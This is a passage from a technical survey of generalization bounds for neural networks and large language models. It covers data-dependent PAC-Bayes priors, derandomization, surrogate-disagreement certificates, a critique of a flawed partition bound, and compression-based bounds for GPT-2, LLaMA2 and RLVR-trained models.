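|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioresponse | 3,000 | 53.1% | 34.4% | 31.4% | 29.1% | 30.5% | 34.5% |
| Spambase | 3,700 | 48.5% | 21.3% | 19.7% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 18.2% |
| Har | 8,200 | 78.9% | 7.2% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| Mammography | 8,900 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 32.1% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

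Training the prior on the first tenth of the data usually improves the certificate the most. After that, the best share depends mainly on how many examples remain. With 90% of Spambase in the prior set, the network's test error is 6.2%, but fewer than 400 examples remain to compute the certificate, and it is three times the test error. On MNIST, the same split leaves 6,000 images, and the certificate keeps improving as the prior set grows.

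The size of the network hardly affects the certificate. On MNIST, it was 3.0% for a network with 179,000 parameters and 2.9% for one with 2.4 million. A held-out test bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters either, for a related reason.

### Comparison with a validation score

If the posterior equals the prior, the PAC-Bayes bound is essentially a held-out test bound, with the certificate set acting as a validation set for a network trained on the prior set. To test how far published bounds go beyond this, Lotfi and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on part of the data and, with no further training, applied Hoeffding's inequality to its errors on the rest. Their bound matched or beat the data-dependent PAC-Bayes bounds from earlier papers, and they conclude that those earlier bounds explain no more about generalization than the prior's low validation error does.

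Their own method led to the same conclusion. They trained a network normally on the prior set and compressed only the changes made afterwards. This gave bounds of 1.4% on MNIST, 16.6% on CIFAR-10, 44.4% on CIFAR-100 and 40.9% on ImageNet. Because they choose the size of the subspace to minimize the bound, that size can show how much learning after the prior improves the bound. The chosen subspaces were very small, and the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

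In the MNIST experiments of Clerico and colleagues, the prior already had an error of 1.08% on the certificate set, and training the posterior reduced it only to 1.04%. The certificate for the final network was 1.44%. A held-out bound for the prior alone, with the same confidence and the same allowance for estimating the error by random draws, is about 1.35%. The extra training lowered the bound by less than the $\log(2\sqrt{n-m})$ term in the PAC-Bayes theorem raised it.

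### When data are scarce

Holding out a validation set is most wasteful when there are only a few dozen examples, so PAC-Bayes bounds ought to have their best chance there. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* tests this on artificial classification tasks with a single input variable and about 30 to 60 examples. In this setting, a computer can optimize the prior, the learning algorithm and even the form of the bound over many similar tasks. The optimized PAC-Bayes bounds were competitive with the Chernoff test bound, a common approximation that uses the small-kl formula with only $\log(1/\delta)$ on the right. But they were looser than the exact binomial test bound, even though test bounds require withholding data from training.

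The logarithmic terms that hardly matter for MNIST loosen the bound substantially here. Suppose a classifier fixed in advance makes 3 errors on 30 examples. At 90% confidence, the binomial bound limits its risk to 21% and the Chernoff bound to about 26%. The small-kl PAC-Bayes bound gives 34%, even if the posterior equals the prior. The paper also proves that no bound derived by the standard PAC-Bayes argument can fall below the Chernoff bound in this case, so matching the binomial bound would take a new proof technique.

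### What the posterior gains from the remaining data

Unlike a test bound, a data-dependent prior withholds no data from the final network, which Dziugaite and colleagues consider a critical difference. But learning from the certificate set moves the posterior away from the prior, which loosens the certificate. For example, when Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the prior of a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network on half the data, its center had a test error of 25.2%. The training objective that gave the tightest certificate, 29.0%, left the stochastic network's test error at 25.4%, so training on the other half brought no improvement. Another objective let the posterior move further and reduced the test error to 23.1%, but the certificate rose to 37.3%. With a much weaker penalty on the KL divergence, the test error was 22.0% and the certificate 86.3%. Ordinary training on nearly all the data gave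 a test error of 19.5%.

A stronger argument for data-dependent priors is that training can minimize the bound without invalidating it, which is not true of a test bound. The bound can also replace a validation set for choosing settings such as the learning rate. Across more than 600 MNIST runs, networks with smaller bounds tended to have lower test errors. A union bound accounts for the search over settings, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues calculate that searching 42 million combinations would add less than 0.001 to the right-hand side of the small-kl bound.

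### The cost in labels and in explanation

The certificate set needs correct labels: 30,000 of them for the 1.55% certificate on MNIST and 15,000 for the 16.7% on CIFAR-10. Reusing these examples for training recovers part of the cost, but the tightest certificates recover very little. Dziugaite and colleagues accept that someone who wants only the tightest bound on a classifier should train on most of the data and keep a small fraction for a held-out bound. (A model pretrained on other data can serve as the prior without using up any of the training set.)

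They defend data-dependent priors as a way to study why SGD generalizes, which a held-out bound cannot explain. A bound with such a prior can connect generalization to stability, meaning how little the later examples change what the network learned from the earlier ones. Their 11% bound for MNIST does this to some extent, because its posterior stays at the weights SGD found and the bound increases with the distance between the posterior and the prior. The 1.5% certificates explain less, since their posteriors hardly move from their priors.

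Neither bound limits what happened while the prior was being trained. Lotfi and colleagues explain what is lost in terms of description length. A data-free bound comes with a code that can compress the training labels, but a data-dependent bound does not, because it leaves out the bits needed to describe the prior. The data-dependent bound would be just as valid even if the prior network had memorized every example in the prior set.

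## Carrying a bound over to the unmodified network

Most of the certificates so far cover a network with random weights or a compressed one. Practical systems often need a single deterministic classifier, as *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) notes, and this is usually the network that ordinary training produced. An error bound for the random or compressed network does not apply to that network without a further argument connecting the two.

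### Drawing one network and keeping it

The simplest way to remove the randomness is to draw one network from the posterior and use it for every prediction. The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds only the average risk over such draws, whereas a *disintegrated* bound covers the particular network drawn. Catoni and, separately, Blanchard and Fleuret published such bounds in 2007, but nobody used them in practice until *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) adapted them to neural networks.

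Suppose that a training procedure chosen in advance turns the sample $S$ into a posterior $Q_S$, and that $h$ is a single draw from $Q_S$. A theorem of Rivasplata and colleagues implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the sample and the draw,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(h)\,\big\|\,R(h)\big)\le\frac{\log\frac{Q_S(h)}{P(h)}+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

The proof is shorter than that of the PAC-Bayes theorem. Multiplying by $P(h)/Q_S(h)$ turns an average over draws from the posterior into an average over draws from the prior, so Maurer's inequality gives

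$$\mathbb E_S\,\mathbb E_{h\sim Q_S}\Big[\frac{P(h)}{Q_S(h)}\,e^{\,n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(h)\|R(h))}\Big]\le 2\sqrt n,$$

and Markov's inequality does the rest.

The average of $\log(Q_S(h)/P(h))$ over draws is the KL divergence, so a typical draw has about the same penalty as the stochastic network. The guarantee is narrower, though, because it holds for one draw from one posterior, while the PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every posterior at once. Someone who draws ten networks and keeps the best has to divide $\delta$ by ten.

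The log ratio also varies from draw to draw, which makes it hard to minimize during training. Viallard and colleagues replace it with a Rényi divergence, which is related to the KL divergence and depends only on the two distributions. Their bound should be looser in theory, but it was easier to optimize and gave better results in their experiments. They calculate that the extra logarithmic terms add only about 0.002 to the right-hand side for 5,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$.

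### Why the noise cannot simply shrink to zero

The drawn network still contains noise from the posterior, which nearly doubled the test error of Dziugaite and Roy's first MNIST network. One possible remedy is to center the posterior on the SGD weights and make it so narrow that every draw is practically the same network.

The KL penalty rules out shrinking the posterior's noise to nearly zero. The KL divergence between two Gaussians grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the prior's noise and the posterior's, so once the posterior is much narrower than the prior, each halving of its noise adds almost 0.69 nats per weight. With 471,000 weights, one halving adds about 325,000 nats, or about six for each of the 55,000 training examples. That alone pushes the error limit above 99%. Narrowing the prior along with the posterior keeps the logarithm constant, but each halving then quadruples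 the term for the distance between their centers.

### Moving to a vote or to the center

Other methods leave the posterior wide and transfer its guarantee to a single predictor built from it, such as the majority vote of all its networks. If the vote is wrong on an input, at least half of the posterior must be wrong on it, so the vote's risk is at most twice the average risk. This factor of two would raise Dziugaite and Roy's bound from 16.1% to 32.2%. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, obtain bounds for single classifiers that are up to twice as tight as popular alternatives, though sometimes with lower accuracy. According to Bazinet and colleagues, this method does not work for stochastic neural networks with more than two classes.

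The network at the center of the posterior is closer to what people deploy. A neural network's loss is not a convex function of its weights. If it were, the loss at the center could never exceed the average loss, and the bound would carry over unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues instead restrict the posterior to weights that change no score by more than a quarter of the margin, on any input. This argument underlies their norm-based bound and helps explain why that bound is vacuous. Keeping the scores that stable in the worst case requires tiny noise, which makes the penalty huge.

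Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, work out exactly what switching off the noise costs. If $\bar w$ is the center of $Q$, then

$$R(\bar w)-\hat R(\bar w)=\big[R(Q)-\hat R(Q)\big]+\big[(R(\bar w)-R(Q))-(\hat R(\bar w)-\hat R(Q))\big].$$

The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the first bracket. The second is the difference between how much switching off the noise changes the loss on new data and how much it changes the loss on the training data. If both losses fall by the same amount, the bracket is zero, however large that amount is. Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound this bracket using measures of how sharply the network's scores respond to small changes in the weights. Their argument needs a smooth loss, so it does not apply directly to the error rate, because the error on each example jumps between 0 and 1. Their CIFAR-10 experiments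 test a training penalty suggested by the theory.

### Certifying a surrogate and counting disagreements

Bazinet and colleagues leave the deployed network and its training alone. They train a second network, the surrogate, which has a tight bound of its own, and measure how often the two give different answers. Let $f$ be the deployed network and $h$ the surrogate. Whenever $f$ is wrong, either $h$ is wrong too or the two disagree:

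$$\mathbf 1[f(x)\ne y]\le\mathbf 1[h(x)\ne y]+\mathbf 1[f(x)\ne h(x)].$$

Averaging both sides over the distribution gives

$$R(f)\le R(h)+\Pr\big[f(x)\ne h(x)\big].$$

A bound from any of the earlier methods limits the first term. The second term does not involve the correct label, so the binomial test bound can limit it using fresh unlabeled inputs.

Suppose the surrogate's risk is at most 3% with 99% confidence, and the two networks disagree on 100 of 10,000 unlabeled images. The binomial upper limit on their disagreement rate is 1.26%, also with 99% confidence. Adding the two bounds gives a risk of at most about 4.3% for the deployed network, with at least 98% confidence. This holds regardless of the deployed network's size and training history, provided the 10,000 images were not used in training either network.

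Bazinet and colleagues applied this to a convolutional network for MNIST with a test error of 0.50% and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84%. They set aside 10,800 MNIST images and 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. The table gives the resulting limits on the errors of the two unmodified networks.

| How the surrogate got its bound | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
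| Compression | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Pick-To-Learn, which builds its own small training subset | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Best other method of choosing a subset | 21.50% | 81.72% |

These are large improvements over a recent norm-based bound for the same MNIST network, which put the error at no more than about 300 million percent. But the best row uses a held-out test bound for the surrogate. The compression and PAC-Bayes surrogates were also pretrained on 20% to 70% of the training data and hardly changed afterwards. The compressed changes took up 0.03 or 0.04 KB, and the KL divergences were below five nats.

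The images set aside in these experiments had labels, so testing the deployed networks on them directly would have given error bounds of about 0.7% on MNIST and 6.4% on CIFAR-10. The surrogate is therefore useful mainly when fresh labels are unavailable or expensive. The same labeled examples can then both train the deployed network and certify the surrogate. On MNIST, using more than one or two thousand unlabeled images brought little improvement.

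The inequality is also loose when the deployed network is better than its surrogate, because it treats every disagreement as an additional error by the deployed network, even when only the surrogate is wrong. The disagreement rate is at least the difference between the two networks' error rates, so the bound can never fall below $2R(h)-R(f)$. The compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate had a test error of 14.95%, so even with unlimited data the bound for the deployed network would be at least about 24%, four times its test error. Improving the deployed network without improving the surrogate would raise this minimum.

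Training the surrogate to imitate the deployed network on the unlabeled inputs can reduce disagreement, but the surrogate then depends on those inputs, so its description length must appear in both terms of the bound. Bazinet and colleagues tried this on two language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative. Using a loss that cannot exceed 0.18, they obtained bounds of 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2, while the test losses were 0.012 and 0.010. The disagreement term is also useful on its own because it limits how much quantizing a model can change its risk, even when neither version has an informative bound.

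### A bound from a partition of the input space

Than and Phan, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, dispense with the surrogate. They divide the space of examples into $K$ regions and count the training examples $n_i$ in each. For the 0–1 loss, their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\gamma^{-\alpha}-\delta$,

$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\hat u\,\alpha\log\gamma}+\frac{(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\log\frac{4K}{\delta}}}{n}\sum_i\sqrt{n_i}+\frac{4T\log\frac{4K}{\delta}}{n},$$

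$$\hat u=\frac{\gamma}{2n}+\frac{\gamma^2}{2}\sum_i\Big(\frac{n_i}{n}\Big)^2+\gamma^2\sqrt{\frac2n\log\frac{2K}{\delta}},$$

where $T$ is the number of regions that contain training examples, and $\gamma\ge1$ and $\alpha$ are constants chosen within certain limits. The stated assumptions are mild: independent examples, a bounded loss, and a partition that does not depend on the training data or the trained network. Using many regions makes $\hat u$ smaller but the last two terms larger.

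Than and Phan computed the bound for 30 published ImageNet classifiers, using 200 regions and 95% confidence. With regions around random points, the bound was 42.2% for a RegNet with 645 million parameters, which had a training error of 5.6% and a test error of 11.8%, and 40.1% for a large vision transformer, which had a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 20.3%. Clustering the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to define the regions lowered the transformer's bound to 30.0%.

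Only the first term of the formula depends on the network. For all 30 classifiers, the bound with random regions is the training error plus 36.65 percentage points. Using the regions from the validation images reduces this constant to 26.5 points, and a perfectly even partition would give about 25.9. Across the networks that Than and Phan compared, the bound's correlation with test error was 0.79, exactly the same as the training error's.

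A bound of this form can't be valid for trained networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a network that fitted 95.2% of random ImageNet labels. With random regions, the formula would limit its error on new images to about 41.5%. But no network can predict random labels better than chance, so its true error is 99.9%.

Than and Phan's proof conditions on the trained network, which is legitimate, but then mistakenly treats the training examples in each region as fresh draws from that region. After conditioning, the examples are no longer fresh, because the network was fitted to them. Union bounds, priors and held-out data are used to handle this dependence. Bazinet and colleagues raised a different objection to the bound, which was that Than and Phan had originally clustered the training images, which the theorem does not permit. The revised version forbids this, but the gap in the proof remains.

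The argument would work if the error rate came from examples the network had not seen, but then a held-out test bound is simpler and much tighter. For the vision transformer, Hoeffding's inequality applied to the 50,000 validation images gives an upper bound of 20.9% on the error rate with 95% confidence, provided that nobody used those images to choose the network. The test bound also requires running the network on about one twenty-fifth as many images as computing the training error, which took 58 hours on one GPU for the RegNet.

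### What disagreement means for rare failures

The surrogate method, unlike the partition bound, rests on a sound inequality, which applies to failures of any kind. Suppose a failure is any output that a fixed rule classifies as dangerous for the given input. If two models give the same output for an input, either both fail or neither does. The deployed model's failure rate is therefore at most the surrogate's failure rate plus the rate at which the two models' outputs differ.

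Now suppose the two models disagree on 1% of inputs and someone has proved that the surrogate never fails. The certified failure rate for the deployed model is still 1%, which is 10,000 times too high to establish a rate of one in a million. Measuring the disagreement more precisely would not help, because the rate would be the same whether the deployed model failed on all of these inputs or gave a different but harmless answer on each.

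Certifying a failure rate of one in a million this way requires the surrogate and the original network to disagree on fewer than one in a million inputs. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about three million fresh inputs with no disagreements. The CIFAR-10 surrogates disagreed with the original networks far more often. The compressed one must have disagreed with the ResNet-18 on at least 9% of images, because their test errors differed by 9 percentage points.

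Counting only disagreements about whether an output is dangerous would give a lower rate. But a program that can recognize dangerous outputs could count the deployed model's failures directly, which would make the surrogate unnecessary. If people have to judge the outputs, a surrogate could save them work, because they would examine only the inputs on which the two models differ. They would still need to know that the surrogate fails less than once in a million inputs. Even if the surrogate made no errors on its training data, the small-kl bound would require at least a million examples for every nat of KL divergence. The 0.04 KB description of the MNIST surrogate comes to more than 200 nats, so certifying that failure rate would require more than 200 million examples.

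## Bounds for large language models

The bounds discussed so far require independent examples and a loss with a known maximum. Language models meet neither condition, because each word in a text depends on the words before it and the usual loss can be arbitrarily large. Researchers have found several ways to deal with these problems, and their theorems bound quite different quantities, from the loss on a new document to the share of new problems a model solves.

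### Whole documents as samples

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* treats a whole document as one example. Words within a document depend on one another, but the documents themselves can be independent draws from one source. The loss on a document of $L$ tokens is the average number of bits per token,

$$-\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log_2 p(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

where $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to token $i$ after seeing the earlier ones. This loss has no maximum, since a model may give almost no probability to a token that then occurs. The remedy is *prediction smoothing*, which mixes the model's predictions $p_\theta$ with a uniform guess over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

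$$p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i})=(1-\alpha)\,p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})+\frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

Smoothing then limits the loss on any token to at most $\log_2(V/\alpha)$ bits. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.1$, this limit is 18.9 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. The researchers pick $\alpha$ after training from a list of eight values, which lengthens the description by three bits.

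The range of the loss multiplies the complexity penalty, and the training text, OpenWebText, contains 9 billion tokens but only about eight million documents. An informative bound therefore requires severe compression. The paper's method, SubLoRA, combines random subspaces with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix at its starting value and adds the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 4, LoRA replaces 589,824 adjustable numbers with 6,144. SubLoRA then generates those 6,144 numbers from a shorter vector.

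For GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, the resulting bound is 12.1 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing. LoRA alone gave a bound of 13.1 bits, and a random subspace alone gave 14.6. The model's error rate in predicting the next token is at most 96.4%, and the correct token is missing from its top 100 guesses at most 58.3% of the time. Four larger models, with up to 849 million parameters, had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. The paper concludes that larger models are more compressible, although the differences are small and the error bounds show no clear trend. The experiments also covered fewer settings for the larger models, so their best achievable bounds may be lower.

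These certificates cover a smoothed, compressed model that is too poor to be useful. Its loss on validation text was 10.5 bits per token, equivalent to choosing among about 1,500 equally likely tokens at each step. Ordinary training gave 4.35 bits, equivalent to about 20 tokens. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. Part of the guarantee also does not depend on word order. Shuffling the tokens within each training sequence made the bound on next-token error vacuous, but the bounds on bits per token and on the top 100 guesses remained nonvacuous.

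### Single tokens as samples

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts every token as an example, even though tokens are not independent. Its argument uses a *martingale*, a running total whose next change averages zero whatever has happened so far. For a fixed model, let $Z_i$ be the expected loss on token $i$, given the text before it, minus the loss on the token that actually occurred. Given the earlier text, $Z_i$ averages zero, so the running total of the $Z_i$ is a martingale.

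This is enough to repair the proof of Hoeffding's inequality, which used independence to turn the mean of a product into a product of means. One can instead average over the last token while holding the earlier text fixed, which gives a factor no larger than before, and then do the same for the token before it. The result is Azuma's inequality. With a prior over models, it implies that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every model $h$,

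$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb E\big[-\log_2p_h(X_i\mid x_{<i})\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big]\le-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\log_2p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i})+\hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac1{P(h)}+\log\frac1\delta}{2m}}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $\hat\Delta$ is the root mean square of the loss ranges.

The left-hand side keeps the contexts $x_{<i}$ from the training text and redraws only the next token, so it does not cover contexts outside that text. If the training text contains "The capital of Australia is", the redrawn token will almost always be "Canberra" again, and a model that has only memorized the sentence still does well. Memorization helps much less at the start of a sentence, where many continuations are possible. Lotfi and colleagues used another language model to estimate the next token's probabilities and found that the token is often quite uncertain.

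They also approximated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found correlations of 97.9% and 99.1% with two measures of performance on other tasks. This is weak evidence, because any quantity that improves with size would correlate with performance across these models. The restriction to known contexts matters less in antibody design, where biologists start from existing sequences and change individual amino acids.

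With the much larger sample, a nonvacuous bound requires far less compression. Rounding the weights of publicly available LLaMA2 models to about two bits each was enough, with no change to the original training.

| Model | Tokens in the data set | Bound, bits per token | Guessing | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M, SubLoRA | 9 billion | 10.49 | 15.62 | 90.4% |
| GPT-2, 124M, rounded after training | 9 billion | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
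| GPT-2, 774M, rounded after training | 9 billion | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, rounded after training | 1.2 trillion | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-70B, rounded after training | 1.2 trillion | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

The bound for the 70-billion-parameter model is nonvacuous but worse than the one for the 7-billion-parameter model. At two bits per weight, the complexity penalty on the error rate is roughly 6 percentage points for the smaller model and 20 for the larger. Subtracting these penalties from the bounds suggests that the larger model makes fewer errors on the text, but the larger penalty from its longer description outweighs this advantage.

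Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones. The best chain used one preceding token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. Chains that used more tokens had worse bounds because they had to store more statistics. GPT-2's bound of 7.6 bits therefore reflects more than the frequencies of neighboring tokens.

### Why the gap shrinks with scale

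Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, bound the same quantity but consider models that grow together with their data. The best use of a fixed computing budget is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At $b$ bits per parameter, the description length per training token is then

$$\mathcal C\approx\frac{b\log2}{20},$$

regardless of the model's size. Azuma's inequality gives a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\mathcal C}$. Finzi and colleagues prove a sharper inequality that takes the variability of the loss into account, so that the main penalty is proportional to $\mathcal C$ itself, which is smaller because $\mathcal C$ is well below 1. Leaving out negligible terms, the bound on the loss of the rounded and smoothed model is

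$$\hat R+\mathcal C\log V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+(\hat R_q-\hat R),$$

where $\hat R$ and $\hat R_q$ are the training losses before and after rounding and $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token around the model's own expectation.

In a typical case with three bits per parameter, $\mathcal C$ is about 1/9 and $\log V$ is about 11. The four penalties are then about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, or 1.8 in total. Adding a training loss of about 2 nats gives a bound of 3.8, compared with 11 for uniform random guessing.

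Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound for Pythia, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The variation $\Sigma$ fell with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as $0.27+8337\,N^{-0.54}$, from about 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 7 billion. The loss from rounding also fell, but these two terms add up to only a fraction of a nat. The other two penalties make up most of the gap, and they stay constant as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed.

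A second argument concerns how much information a model absorbs from its data. Finzi and colleagues estimate this much as Yang and colleagues did for image classifiers, by subtracting the final model's loss on the training tokens from the losses recorded during training. For Pythia, the estimate grew roughly as the square root of the model's size. A model with 100 times the parameters and 100 times the data would then contain only ten times the information, and $\mathcal C$ would fall tenfold. At the sizes they tested, this estimate gave looser bounds than counting bits, and it would give tighter ones only above about 20 to 30 billion parameters.

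The estimate is not a proof, however, because it subtracts the length of the data as encoded by the final model. A proof would need to subtract the length of the shortest possible encoding, which could be shorter. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their argument does not explain why the information grows so slowly.

### Sparse features and a frozen model

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* measures simplicity in a model's activations instead of its weights. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The certificate starts with the loss of a stand-in model limited to a chosen pool of these features. It then adds the difference in loss between the stand-in and the original model, an allowance for inputs that need other features, and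 a penalty for choosing the pool.

The theorem assumes that the evaluation sequences are independent and were drawn after the language model and the autoencoder were complete, so the number of parameters is already irrelevant, as in any held-out test. The researchers concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model gives a tighter bound. With their 70,000 sequences, it would add less than 0.1 bits to GPT-2 Small's measured loss, while the penalty for choosing the pool adds 7.0 bits. They defend the looser bound as an explanation that links generalization to sparsity.

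The numbers do not support that link. The pool for GPT-2 Small was not a small subset, since it contained 24,390 of the dictionary's 24,576 features. The paper's formula counts about 24,600 nats for choosing it. The same pool can be specified by the 186 features it leaves out, which takes only about 1,090 nats and would reduce the penalty from 7.0 to about 1.5 bits. In the experiments, the pool came from separate calibration data, so it was fixed before the evaluation and needed no penalty.

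### The pretrained model as a reference point

The decoder may contain a complete pretrained model if that model does not depend on the examples used to compute the bound. For a new task, the bound then counts only the changes to the model, even if the model has billions of weights.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* compares error bounds for GPT-2 trained with SubLoRA from random weights and from pretrained weights. For recognizing whether two questions mean the same thing, pretraining lowered the bound from 72%, which is worse than the 50% error of guessing, to 35%. For judging whether sentences are grammatical, it lowered the bound from 53% to 39%.

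Searching for a good prompt adapts a model without changing its weights. The candidates are then prompts, and a language model can supply the prior because it assigns a probability to every possible text. In 2023, Akinwande and colleagues used this idea with thousands of examples to obtain bounds for image classification within a few percentage points of the test error. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* applies it to a few hundred examples by conditioning the prior on a description of the task.

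The task was to detect hate speech with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model. Given an introductory statement that a prompt for this purpose would follow, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a log-probability of −17.4, so its complexity was only 17.4 nats. Its training error was 13.1%, its test error was 11.2%, and its bound was 46.8% with 90% confidence. Without an introduction, the best bound was 88.2%. Searching for accuracy alone produced a much longer prompt with a training error of 8.7%, but its test error was 14.1% and its bound was vacuous. The differences in test error were within the margin of uncertainty.

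### Bounding how often a model solves new problems

Zhu and colleagues bound success at a task. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's answers to prompts. Let $h$ be an update to a fixed pretrained model and $r(x,y)$ the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The bounded quantity is the expected score on new prompts,

$$\mathcal R(h)=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_h(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

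where $\pi_h(\cdot|x)$ is the updated model's distribution over answers. If correct answers score 1 and others 0, this is the probability that the model solves a new problem. The guarantee is a lower limit, since a high score is good.

A language model picks its tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on its weights. To separate this randomness from the weights, Zhu and colleagues use the *Gumbel-max trick*. For each possible token $v$ at step $t$, the model computes a score $\ell_{t,v}$. Draw a random number $\xi_{t,v}$ for each token from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and choose

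$$y_t=\arg\max_v\Big(\frac{\ell_{t,v}}{\tau}+\xi_{t,v}\Big),$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. This gives every token exactly its usual probability. If two tokens should have probabilities of 90% and 10%, for instance, the first starts with a lead of $\log9$, and the noise overturns that lead one time in ten. The noise has the same distribution for every model, and once it is drawn, the whole answer is a deterministic function of the prompt, the noise and the update.

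The usual proof then works with the prompts and the noise as the sample. For $m$ prompts with $n$ answers each, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every update $h$ satisfies

$$\mathcal R(h)\ge\hat R_{m,n}(h)-\Delta\Big(1+\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\log2+2\log C(h)+\log\frac2\delta}{2m}}.$$

Here $\hat R_{m,n}(h)$ is the average score on the training prompts, $C(h)$ is the length in bits of the update's description, and $\Delta$ is the range of the score. The 1 in the brackets accounts for the limited number of prompts, and $1/\sqrt n$ accounts for the limited number of answers to each. With 64 answers per prompt, the second term is an eighth of the first.

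The Gumbel construction allows a single theorem to cover the sampled answers for all possible updates. It is not strictly necessary for a finished model, whose average score on each prompt is a fixed number that anyone can estimate by sampling more answers. The construction also extends to tasks with several turns, such as querying a database, if the environment is deterministic or its randomness can be separated in the same way. It does not cover live tools or environments that change after training.

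### Fitting the update into a kilobyte

With about 500,000 prompts, a penalty of 0.1 requires an update that can be described in a few kilobytes. In *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ddkang explains that this is more than 500 times smaller than the smallest ordinary LoRA update for a model with four billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues reach this size in stages. Only the final update counts toward the theorem's penalty, so earlier stages can use much larger models and updates.

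They start from Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model, and train a *teacher* by reinforcement learning with a large LoRA update. They then use *on-policy distillation* to train a *student*, the same pretrained model with a far smaller update. The student writes its own answers, and at every token the training pushes its probabilities toward the teacher's. This gives the student much more information than a single score at the end of each answer would.

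The student's update uses a method called TinyLoRA. It approximates each pretrained weight matrix by a product $U\Sigma V^\top$ that keeps only the matrix's 16 most important directions, and restricts the change to

$$\Delta W=U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{16}v_iP_i\Big)V^\top.$$

The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices, and the decoder can compute $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ from the pretrained weights, so the description only has to include the 16 numbers $v_i$ for each weight matrix, or 3,984 numbers across all 249 matrices. Zhu and colleagues then round each number to one of five values and compress the result. The complete description is less than 1,000 bytes, including 80 bits for the five values and 4 bits for how many values there are.

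The last of the four tasks in the table is to translate questions into database queries. The penalties are calculated from the description lengths at 95% confidence. They include 2.2 points for measuring the score on a random sample of 4,096 prompts instead of all of them.

| Task | Prompts | Description | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
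| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

These penalties agree with the gap of 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report between the student's accuracy and the guarantee. On the first three tasks, the student's accuracy was another 6 to 11 points below the teacher's, so compression lowered the guaranteed accuracy about as much as the bound did. On text-to-SQL, which had far more prompts and a student close to its teacher in accuracy, the guarantee was only 8 points below the teacher's accuracy.

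Further experiments removed or replaced parts of the procedure. Training the small update directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the guarantees by 15 points on average. Replacing TinyLoRA with the smallest ordinary LoRA update made the bound vacuous at every level of rounding. With that ordinary update, a model half the size had a guarantee only slightly above guessing and below the same model's accuracy without the update. ddkang also reports that rounding to one bit per number ruined every version, while high precision lengthened the description faster than it improved accuracy.

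### What the guarantee establishes

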